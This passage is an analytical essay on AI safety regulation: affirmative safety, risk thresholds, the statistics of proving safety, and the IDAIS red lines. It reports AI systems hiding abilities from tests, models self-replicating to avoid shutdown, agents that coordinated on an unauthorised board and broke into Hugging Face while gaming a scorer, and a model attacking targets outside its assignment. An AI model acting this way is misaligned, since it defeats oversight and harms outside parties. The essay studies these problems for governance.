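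*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) defined the term as "a proactive case" by those who develop or deploy high-risk AI "that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds". Two of the co-authors, Joshua Clymer and David Krueger, had just worked on a companion paper, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), in which they and their colleagues complained that researchers kept asking developers for evidence of safety without spelling out what that evidence should look like.

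*Affirmative safety* has a regulator decide which kinds of harm to cover and how much risk of each is acceptable. The developer then has to show that its development and deployment practices keep the risk below that level. This division is sensible because a company that set its own limit could choose one it already met.

Wasil and colleagues gave eight sample categories with a threshold for each.

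| Sample threshold | Categories of risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; other major threats to national security; widespread loss of control over AI |
| 1 in 10,000 | Widespread bias and discrimination; misinformation that threatens democracy or national security |
| 1 in 1,000 | Economic shock; unprecedented concentration of power |

They offered the numbers only as illustrations, not as a ranking of the issues. Even so, a regulator might hesitate to accept a one in 1,000 chance of an unprecedented concentration of power, which could be as hard to reverse as some of the dangers in the top row.

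The developer could draw on three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice helps to train an AI system on a task, and an expert then checks whether the system learned the task or only learned to give answers that the novice would believe. People who supervise a model more capable than themselves are in the novice's position. OpenAI had run a version of this experiment by having a model the size of its earlier GPT-2 supervise the training of GPT-4.

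Behaviour can be misleading evidence because a model might act well only when it detects that it is being checked. Cognitive evidence comes from the model's internal workings. Wasil and colleagues imagine a test with 100 models that all give the same answers to a chosen set of questions. Some follow instructions for honest reasons, but an unknown number would ignore them if they thought the evaluator was not paying attention. The developer has to identify the deceptive models by examining only their internal workings. No developer could yet do this reliably. Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from research into the internal circuits of neural networks that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

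Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the system. Ideally, the developer would use a new method of construction that mathematically guaranteed safe behaviour. One candidate is software that carries its own proof of safety, which Russell had described to the Senate. If researchers found a method that worked for powerful AI, governments might require developers to use it for the most capable models. Researchers had not found one by 2024, so a developer would have had to rely mostly on behavioural evidence.

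A good model in a badly run company can still cause harm, so Wasil and colleagues would also examine three operational practices. A developer would have to show that it could protect the model from theft. It might submit to an inspection of its safety culture, as nuclear plants do when International Atomic Energy Agency teams interview staff and watch them work. It would also need an emergency plan, with a way to alert officials and shut down a dangerous experiment quickly.

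The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already given American companies official advice on AI risk in its *AI Risk Management Framework* of January 2023, which applies to AI systems of every size. Following it was voluntary, and NIST let each company decide how much risk was acceptable. The framework recommends that development and deployment stop "in a safe manner" when the risk is unacceptable. Wasil and colleagues strongly agreed with that, but they wanted a regulator to decide whether the risk was unacceptable.

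They were less clear about the standard of proof that a developer would have to meet.

### One in 100,000 of what?

The sample thresholds also have no unit. Wasil and colleagues had just quoted an international standard for electronic safety equipment that calls a failure "frequent" if its chance is above one in 1,000 per year, but they left out "per year" in their own table. A risk of one in 100,000 adds up to about one in 1,000 over a century if it is per year, but to about one in 270 every year if it is per day. If it is per prompt, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

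It is also unclear which event the regulator should count. For biological weapons, the table gives the chance that they "lead to a major global security risk", which is the probability of a risk. Two honest experts could disagree about whether that had happened in a given year. Each developer also has to meet the threshold separately, so ten developers who only just met it would together create a risk of about one in 10,000.

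Suppose that a regulator settles all this and asks a developer to prove by testing that its model fails less than once in 100,000 trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound by asking how high *p* could be before a clean record became less than 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

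After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. To lower that upper limit to one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 474,000 if one fails.

The 95% confidence level is a rough standard of proof here. A regulator that wanted 99% confidence would require about 460,000 clean trials, while one that accepted 50%, as in an ordinary dispute over money, would require about 69,000. Meeting the same threshold can therefore take nearly seven times as many trials under one standard as under another.

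A developer could easily put 300,000 prompts to a chatbot, but this would usually not show that the threshold had been met. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative of the conditions in which people will use the model, and test prompts are usually neither. If testers write 300 questions about dangerous viruses and have a computer reword each one 1,000 times, the model will tend to treat all versions of a question alike. The result provides little more evidence than 300 trials, which puts the bound at about 1%.

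Unrepresentative testing is harder to fix. People who want a dangerous answer keep changing the request until something works, and they can then share the wording, so a failure that never came up in testing may happen thousands of times in a week. Users may connect the model to tools that the testers never tried, and anyone who stole a copy could train it to stop refusing. The model may also behave differently in a test. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, including an episode during Anthropic's testing of Claude 3 Opus.

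Even with an exact failure rate per prompt, a regulator can't calculate the probability of catastrophe without knowing how many dangerous requests people will make and how often a bad answer leads to a disaster. Suppose people make a million dangerous requests a year and one bad answer in 1,000 ends in a catastrophe. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests then gives ten bad answers a year, and the risk of catastrophe is about one in 100 per year. If the threshold is one in 100,000 per year, that risk is a thousand times too high. The developer would need a failure rate of one in 100 million, and about 300 million trials without a failure to prove it. If people made only ten dangerous requests a year, the original failure rate would be 100 times lower than necessary.

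These inputs are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. Most people who received a dangerous answer would still need materials, skill and a wish to kill, which all lie outside the model. For loss of control, it is hard to define a trial. A tester can check whether a model tries to escape from a simulated office, but cannot release it into 300,000 copies of the world to measure how often it causes a disaster.

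### Why nuclear engineers can use such numbers

Wasil and colleagues took much of their inspiration from nuclear power. They report that a reactor's designers must show that damage to its core is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Unlike their own threshold, this one applies to a single reactor, is measured per year, and refers to a physical event that engineers can recognise.

By the 3/*n* rule, showing from operating experience alone that a reactor's risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. That is more than all the world's power reactors have yet run between them, so engineers work from smaller failures instead. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a storm that cuts off a plant's outside power, and work out what else would have to go wrong before the core overheated. They know roughly how often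 pumps, valves and backup generators fail because there have been enough such failures across many plants to estimate the rates.

In a simplified example, a nuclear plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail in one of every 1,000 such outages, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case in ten. Multiplying these rates gives core damage by this route once in 200,000 years. The engineers add up the frequencies of all the routes they can think of and compare the total with the limit. They call this method probabilistic risk assessment, and Miotti wanted AI regulators to borrow from it.

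Nuclear engineers' risk estimates can be badly wrong. Multiplying failure probabilities works only if each figure accounts for events that could cause several failures at once, such as the 2011 tsunami that flooded most of the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Engineers may also overlook a possible route to a meltdown. But they have failure records for the parts, a physical theory of how the parts interact, and a few real meltdowns to check their results against. AI developers have none of these for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. They cannot divide a language model into components with known failure rates, and no AI system has yet caused a disaster of the kind that the thresholds describe.

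Wasil and colleagues recognised the importance of understanding, and they quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Seals on the shuttle's rockets had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman considered this a warning, not the reassurance some people took it for, because the seals were not supposed to erode and nobody fully understood why they did. By the same reasoning, behaviour that a developer cannot explain should count against its case for safety even when the behaviour has done no harm.

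Another nuclear figure shows how easy it is to misstate such numbers when borrowing them from another field. *Taking control* described the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 0.1% safety goal as a requirement that a reactor have less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people who live nearby. *Affirmative safety* has a similar statement in its main text but corrects it in a footnote, which explains that the goal is 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. If those other risks killed five in every 10,000 people each year, reactor accidents could add at most five deaths per ten million people. A flat 0.1% chance of death would be 2,000 times as high.

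### Later work on thresholds

Other proposals supplied the missing unit. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggested that companies define their safety levels by yearly risk. Its *Responsible Scaling* offers a range for the ASL-4 threshold from one in 10,000 per year down to one in 10 billion, which is too wide to give a regulator much guidance. It sets the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower than whatever ASL-4 figure a company chooses. IAPS's thresholds apply to the risk before safeguards, to decide when a model needs them, while the threshold in *Affirmative safety* applies to the risk that remains after precautions, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

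*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an essay written while Donald Trump was president-elect, would let laboratories build more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of it was below about 0.002% per year, or one in 50,000. The essay describes this as the threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors, though it is five times stricter than the core-damage limit that Wasil and colleagues cite. The comparison is also odd because core damage can ruin a power station without killing anyone, whereas loss of control might kill everyone, which would seem to call for a much lower limit.

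In 2025 several writers kept this division of labour but said less about numerical thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes "an affirmative safety regime" in which states decide how much risk to tolerate and developers show that they stay within it. One hope is that companies would release models in phases and compete to make the better case for safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) refers readers to Wasil and colleagues for sample thresholds, but it concerns a single central project whose board would set the limits. That removes the competition between companies, but the board would be judging its own project.

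Evidence that models met such limits remained scarce. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, reports a suggestion that developers might rely on capability tests in the short term and on mathematical models or formal proofs later. If a model plainly lacks a dangerous ability, developers do not need to estimate precisely how often it would use that ability. They can then avoid the 300,000 trials, but only while models fail the tests by a wide margin.

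Some developers adopted the language of affirmative safety without setting numerical limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's promise to write an "affirmative case" once its models could do advanced AI research. The company would explain how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels", but it did not say what level was acceptable. The reviewers also found little justification for the company's belief that its planned safeguards would be sufficient. In a November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the industry's adoption of safety cases as inconsistent and noted that experts still disagreed about whether such cases suit general-purpose AI.

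By May 2026 some laws and official guidelines required developers to provide reviewable evidence about hidden objectives and loss of control. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish claims about either. It calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the inference from what testers observed to what the developer asserts. A developer could make its test reproducible by publishing all 300,000 of its prompts and letting anyone rerun them, but it would still have no evidence for inferring a yearly risk of catastrophe from the answers.

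## Red lines: what developers were asked to show would not happen

### Five lines from Beijing

A rule does not need numerical limits on risk if it names things that no AI system may do. Members of the International Dialogues on AI Safety took this approach at their second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. On the first day, the scientists compared research plans and ideas for regulation, and agreed on a statement. On the second, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though this was not a commitment to act.

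Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao all signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. The statement has five red lines, and the signatories expected to add more at later meetings. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who also signed, said he had found "remarkable agreement" on the lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). Their general wording probably made it easier to agree.

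| Red line | What no AI system should do | Ability or conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system at least as capable, "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Ability |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Conduct |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Conduct |
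| Cyberattacks | Be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Ability |
| Deception | Be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | Ability |

The Beijing signatories wrote that the onus "should be on developers to convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be ...". They suggested that developers do this through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The word "convincingly" gives developers the burden of persuasion, so evidence that leaves people unsure is not enough. But the signatories did not say whom developers had to convince. The Ditchley signatories had earlier wanted proof "to regulators' satisfaction", in the text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety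 as a Global Public Good*, signed later in Venice, named "domestic authorities". The Beijing signatories also did not say whether developers needed their proof before training a system or only before releasing it.

They were more specific about governments, each of which should immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability, so that officials know what exists and can stop a dangerous model from spreading. Registration alone requires a developer only to file papers. The same week, a group of Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law with a similar idea, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. Developers would have to register "critical AI systems", including foundation models above an unspecified size, and have them tested every year. The draft would fully exempt free, open-source models.

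The Beijing signatories also wanted countries to lose access to global markets if their rules against crossing the red lines fell short of a common standard. International auditors would examine each country's regulations, but nobody would examine a developer's evidence unless those regulations provided for it. Companies in a country with lax rules would lose their foreign customers however careful they were, and a careless company could keep selling abroad from a strict country until its regulator noticed. The threat would also be weakest against companies with a large home market, which most frontier developers have because they are American or Chinese.

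People who sign a joint statement may not agree with every clause. The Beijing signatories asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but later that month one of them, Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, suggested at least 10 or 15%. He went further than the statement on the burden of proof. Concordia AI reports that he wanted all future models to undergo safety or security certification.

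### What a system can do and what it does

Three of the red lines concern what a system is *able* to do: copy or improve itself, carry out a serious cyberattack, or deceive its overseers. A developer can show that a system lacks an ability only by having skilled people try hard to bring it out and fail, and a single success proves the opposite. A system that could carry out a serious cyberattack but always refused would still be over the line. The developer might reply that "system" means the model together with its filters, so one that always refuses is not able to attack anyone, but this holds only until somebody talks the model out of refusing or steals a copy without the filters.

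The power-seeking line covers a system's actions, and the weapons line covers its effect on the people who use it. A very capable system might never cross either, but to prove in advance that it won't, the developer needs a reliable test of what the system will try to do. As Hubinger had admitted, nobody had one. Once a system is in use, its conduct is easier to judge than its abilities, because actions leave records that an investigator can read, while an ability may go unnoticed until the system uses it.

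Most industry tests check for capabilities "that developers hope not to see" and do not verify safety, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Such tests suit red lines about what a system can do, if the testers try hard enough, but they provide a regulator with much less evidence about conduct.

The ability lines also limit progress, because a developer can meet them only by keeping a system weak in the relevant respect, whereas it can meet the conduct lines by controlling a strong system better. Some of the restricted abilities are useful. For example, a system that can attack networks unaided could help a company find holes in its own network, though it could also help criminals.

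### Four qualifiers

A developer and a regulator could disagree about each of the words that soften the red lines. Suppose an engineer tells a model to copy itself to another server, and the model does so without help. It had human approval but no human assistance, so it has crossed the line if a permitted copy needs both, which is the more natural reading of "approval and assistance". In any case, approval matters little to a line about ability, because a model that can make a working copy of itself after a one-sentence instruction could very probably do so without the instruction.

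Whether an AI system has increased its power "unduly" is a moral judgement that no test can measure. For example, an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, may request more computing time to finish a job. This increases its power slightly, but few people would mind. A regulator could make the red line usable by replacing "unduly" with a list of prohibited gains, such as passwords, money or computers that nobody gave the system.

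Whether a model "substantially" increases someone's ability to design a weapon depends on who the person is and what they could do before. Imagine a trial in which 100 novices use a search engine and another 100 also have the model. Five in the first group and ten in the second produce a plan that experts judge workable. The regulator says the model doubled the success rate, and the developer says it helped five people in 100. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that wide in roughly one such trial in five, so the outcome could easily depend on who bears the burden of proof. The rest of the weapons red line is harder to interpret, because the two conventions bind states and it is unclear how software could violate them.

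"Consistently" has the worst effect of the four. A model that misled its testers in one evaluation out of ten would not be doing so consistently, but that one evaluation might decide whether it was released.

### Why proof has to start with deception

The deception line comes last in the statement, but a developer needs to prove it first. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can copy itself. The developer's tests catch nine out of ten models that have this ability and never accuse a model that lacks it. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

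(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose that half of the models with the ability would recognise the test and fail on purpose. Of all the models that can copy themselves, 55% would then pass: the half that pretend, and a tenth of the rest. The chance that a model which passed can copy itself rises to

(0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8) ≈ 12%

If every model with the ability would hide it, the regulator learns nothing from the test, and the chance that the model has it stays at 20%. The same reasoning applies to the red lines on cyberattacks and weapons. A model could pass a test for power seeking just by behaving well while someone is watching.

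A model that can deceive its testers might also hide that ability from a test of deception. A model too weak to notice that it is being tested, or to keep up a pretence from one task to the next, cannot deceive anyone consistently, and a capability evaluation may be enough to establish this weakness. For stronger models, the developer needs evidence that the model cannot shape by choosing its answers, such as evidence about its internal workings. In 2024, evidence of that kind was still too weak to rely on. A developer with a strong model and only behavioural tests therefore could not have met the Beijing demand on any of the five red lines.

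### Three hard cases

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in the title of a paper that frontier AI systems "have surpassed the self-replicating red line". According to BGR, which reported on the paper before other scientists had reviewed it, the researchers told two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to clone themselves on ordinary commercial hardware. In one scenario the model had to copy itself to avoid a shutdown, and in the other to start a chain of copies. Over ten trials, Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in 50% of cases and Alibaba's in 90%.

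Ten trials give only a rough idea of the success rate. If Meta's model succeeded in five, its true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. This hardly matters for a line about ability, since one success is enough. A better objection is that the researchers asked for the copies and supplied the computers. Meta and Alibaba also let anyone download these models, whereas a company like OpenAI keeps its best models on guarded servers, and such a model would first have to copy its own files off them without permission. The two models arguably crossed the replication line as the statement worded it. They did not show the danger that presumably lay behind it, a system that people cannot switch off. The Fudan researchers could have unplugged their copies. To show that danger, a copy would have to find and keep its own hardware while its owners tried to remove it.

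A rule can set a warning level below the red line, so that a worrying result is recorded without being treated as a catastrophe. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a risk framework with both early-warning indicators and red lines for self-replication, cyberattacks, deception and several other dangers. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the laboratory then checked 18 leading models against both.

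The same red line covers improvement, which the signatories defined to include building new systems of similar or greater ability. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September, the company reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

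Whether this crossed the line is *too vague to decide*. Anthropic's staff approve the work and contribute to it, so Claude does not improve itself "without" them. But the line concerns what Claude could do if they stopped, and a count of code written under supervision does not measure that. The human share of the work could also shrink a great deal before anyone would say it was gone. An engineer who glances at 200 changes a day and accepts them all has explicitly approved each one. The line cannot be meaningfully applied here until somebody specifies how much a person must understand before their approval counts.

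The third case involved real damage to an outside company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that it had found on 20 July that its own agents, whose skill at cyberattacks it had been testing, were probably responsible, and that it had then moved to contain them. METR investigated independently and reported the same month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

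The agents arguably crossed the cyberattack line. They broke into a real company, Hugging Face, and according to METR they organised the break-in among themselves. Some doubt remains because the signatories gave no figure for "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". But the line is about ability, so the agents did not need to cause such losses, and 700 agents able to break into Hugging Face could very likely have caused them.

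The red line on power seeking is too vague to settle whether the agents crossed it. They gained access that nobody had given them, which most people would call undue. But the signatories wrote of actions "to" increase a system's power, and if METR is right, the agents sought the access in order to do well in a test. OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, which shows that it did not know what they were doing. This does not establish that they crossed the deception line, because a developer can be unaware of what its agents are doing without anybody misleading it.

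OpenAI was still testing these agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so a duty to prove safety before release would not have prevented the attack. It happened during a test meant to provide evidence about the red line on cyberattacks. A developer that carries the burden of proof therefore has to show first that its tests are safe to run.

### Objections to the lines

The most common complaint about the red lines is that they are vague. Futurism called the Venice statement "relatively vague" on what the risks were and how they might arise. The Beijing signatories had partly anticipated this complaint, asking for methods to turn the lines into tests before there was a "meaningful risk" that any system would cross one. The work was still unfinished in 2025, when the ITU reported that Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of the dialogues, was calling for more research to define the lines.

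The Beijing signatories did not name a judge to decide what "unduly" and "substantially" mean, so each developer can interpret the words for itself. Vague terms such as "reasonable care" work in law because courts give them a meaning case by case.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting wants scientists from several countries to work out which capabilities to test, what evidence a developer should provide before deployment, and how to check a system without exposing the developer's trade secrets. But Dong thinks it is naive to expect verification to take all the politics out of technology, and considers where to place red lines a political question. A biologist can measure how much a model helps a novice, but has no special authority to decide how much help is too much.

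The statement also had no means of enforcement. Concordia AI pointed out that Zhipu AI and ByteDance had not committed to any concrete safety measure, although a senior figure from each had signed. The signatories' defence is that scientists cannot bind companies and can only tell governments how to. They returned to the problem in Venice, at a meeting that focused on ways to enforce the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Zeng, Guan and colleagues want red lines to constrain the people and organisations behind AI as well as the systems. Their lead author, Yi Zeng, signed at both Ditchley and Venice. The addition is sensible because a company, unlike a model, can be fined by a court.

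A harder objection is that systems have already passed some of the lines. If the Fudan result counts, two models that anyone could download had crossed the replication line, and nobody could have recalled every copy. One reply is that drivers break speed limits too, which is a reason to enforce them. This works for the cyberattack line, because a developer can still contain its agents. For self-replication, a regulator would probably have to redraw the line closer to the harm, for example at copies that survive a determined attempt to remove them. Doing this once, with an explanation, is reasonable, but developers would never have to prove anything if the regulator moved the line whenever a model reached it.

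### From Beijing to London

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Its signatories declared that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". By that account, some systems had approached or crossed the red line on deception, depending on how often they succeeded in undermining those efforts. Concordia AI saw more urgency in this statement than in the earlier ones, but it was not neutral, because its chief executive had signed. Other signatories included a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI.

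IDAIS summarises the Shanghai demands on developers as a requirement for "safety assurance", with rigorous evaluations, attempts by testers to make the model misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. This is weaker than the Beijing demand for a convincing demonstration, because a developer could do all of it and still get an inconclusive result. The signatories also wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. These lines would cover actions that AI must never take, whereas three of the five Beijing lines had covered abilities, which models were acquiring. A line about actions would allow a company to build a system capable of attacking a bank, as long as the system never did so.

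On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly. Its first 200 signatories, including ten Nobel prize winners, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They suggested several possible red lines, including bans on designing biological weapons, on mass surveillance and on AI that impersonates people. A ban on mass surveillance restricts what governments and companies do with AI, so a developer could not show in advance that nobody would break it. The signatories wanted all providers of advanced AI to be "accountable to shared thresholds", but did not say who would have to prove that a provider had stayed within them.

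*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, also says that developers must not design systems to be capable of self-replication or self-improvement. A developer could use its design records to show that it had complied. But language models often acquire abilities that nobody designed, so a company could truthfully say that it never meant its model to copy itself, even if the model can. The declaration covers some of those cases by requiring independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system whose controllability is "not obvious". The reviewers could prohibit the system. The declaration therefore specifies who would decide and when, which the Beijing statement did not.

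The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, was about a more immediate problem. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, Russell and others called on states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. They expected that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. Their priorities were to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and improve the capacity to evaluate them. Most of these measures prepare societies for systems that have already crossed the Beijing red lines on weapons and cyberattacks, or soon will. Tsinghua University published its account on 3 June, less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker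 directing them.

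## The argument of the 2024 Science paper, premise by premise

### How the burden of proof entered the paper

In the first version of their paper, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published in October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed that regulators get access to advanced systems before deployment and test them for dangerous capabilities themselves. They did not yet ask developers to prove anything. Stricter measures would apply to "AI systems with hazardous capabilities", so a regulator who tested a system and found none would have little reason to hold it back.

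The first version did ask governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models. An applicant for a licence normally has to show something, but the co-authors did not say what. In an attached policy supplement, they called for licences, a registry of AI systems, whistleblower protection, and powers for regulators to audit developers and pause their work, according to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*. A regulator needs a reason to pause a developer's work, so that power also left much of the burden with the government.

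In a revised preprint of 12 November 2023, Bengio and colleagues added one clause about "putting the onus on companies". In the *Science* version of 20 May 2024, they expanded the clause into a paragraph on safety cases and added that developers should "carry the burden of proof".

Bengio had held this view for some time. At the British summit in early November, eight technology firms agreed to let the United Kingdom and its partners test their models. In The Logic's *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*, he said that governments should not have to search for misuse, and that companies should demonstrate safety to independent scientists working for the government. He proposed denying a licence to any company that could not do this, and revoking the licence of any that later misbehaved. His main recommendation in a statement to American senators on 6 December was that developers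 of potentially catastrophic systems should have to demonstrate safety "prior to full training and deployment", which leaves room for small trial runs that produce some evidence. The paper may have progressed more slowly only because its two dozen co-authors took time to agree.

### The premises and the conclusion

Bengio and colleagues do not number their premises, and some of them stand outside the paragraph on safety cases. Put in order, the argument is:

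1. Tests can reveal dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out.
2. Governments may not build the expertise they need for such tests in time.
3. Developers know their own systems best.
4. Some of the possible harms are irreversible.
5. Companies in other safety-critical industries already have to make a case for safety.
6. The demand is light while AI systems have limited capabilities, because it is easier to show that a weak system is safe.

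Therefore, developers of frontier AI should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

The conclusion allows some risk, within limits that governments would set. The University of Oxford's press release described a stricter requirement, that companies "demonstrate their systems cannot cause harm". Taken literally, that requirement is impossible to meet, as is the AI Now Institute's demand for proof of no harm.

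Because the claim is about a developer's plans, the developer could make a good case for a dangerous model that it keeps in a secure building for a few vetted researchers. It could fail to make one for a weaker model that it plans to publish for anyone to modify.

### Ruling a danger out

On one view, the limits of testing are an ordinary problem that better tests will deal with. Engineers build bridges without proof that they will never fall. Similarly, if skilled people search hard for a dangerous capability and find nothing, that is evidence that the model lacks it, and more searching strengthens the evidence.

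Testing can rule out a danger only while the tests include tasks that the model cannot do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. That result is a lower bound, but a developer needs an upper bound to rule out a danger, and a test that is too easy for the model cannot provide one. A time horizon does not measure danger, but a test of hacking or virology has the same problem once a model passes nearly all of it.

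Models can also tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. The experiment did not measure whether models cheat on tests they recognise, but it makes it harder to assume that a model will behave outside the laboratory as it does inside.

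The premise has therefore become truer since 2024, at least for the strongest models. This is a problem for developers who have to prove safety, because they depend on the same tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American federal framework for relying on measurements that do not exist. There are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer cannot know what will satisfy a regulator until they agree on how to measure the danger.

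### Who can read the proof

The doubt about government expertise seems to undermine the conclusion it is meant to support. If officials know too little to test a model, they also know too little to judge a company's argument that the model is safe. A confident 300-page document could then be worse than having no document, because officials would approve it without understanding it.

However, checking work is usually easier than producing it. A tax inspector can find an omission in a company's books without having kept them. An inspector of AI models would need the skill to notice what the developer left out, but a small expert team could do this for a handful of frontier models. Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to employ such experts and auditors and to run their own tests, rather than merely receive the paperwork.

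By 2026 one government had a team of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of the simulated runs, by going through software the targets relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. Government scientists could thus find a serious problem in one of the world's most capable models and measure how much worse it had become.

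They could do so only because OpenAI gave them the model and turned off the filters. The institute had no power to stop the release. It published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out Astra, though OpenAI may have known the result earlier. The institute's success weakens the claim that governments cannot learn to test in time. It also makes a burden of proof more practical, since at least one public body could now tell a good case from a bad one on cyberattacks, though few governments have an equivalent.

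### Knowledge and self-interest

A developer has the training data, the records of every experiment and the people who built the model, while an outsider who types questions into a website has none of these. Developers may still know too little about their systems, even if they know more than anyone else. In the first version of their paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers could so far test large models only by trial and error, and that some capabilities come to light well after deployment. In a recent example, OpenAI failed for a week to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

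Developers also have a financial stake in the results of safety tests. Suppose a test mistakenly clears a dangerous model one time in ten, and a company runs ten independent versions of it and reports only the best result. The chance that at least one version clears the model is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and the company can report that result without falsifying any data.

A developer's bias would be a good reason to have someone else judge its case, but it is a weaker reason not to require the developer to present one. Courts expect claimants to be biased, which is why someone else decides. For AI, the equivalent would be to make the company give all its results to an independent reviewer. Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) put outside audits before deployment among their three preferred measures, all of which had more than 60% agreement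 in each of the four risk areas covered. The survey records what experts expect to work. Few frontier models had been audited, so there was little evidence of whether audits work in practice.

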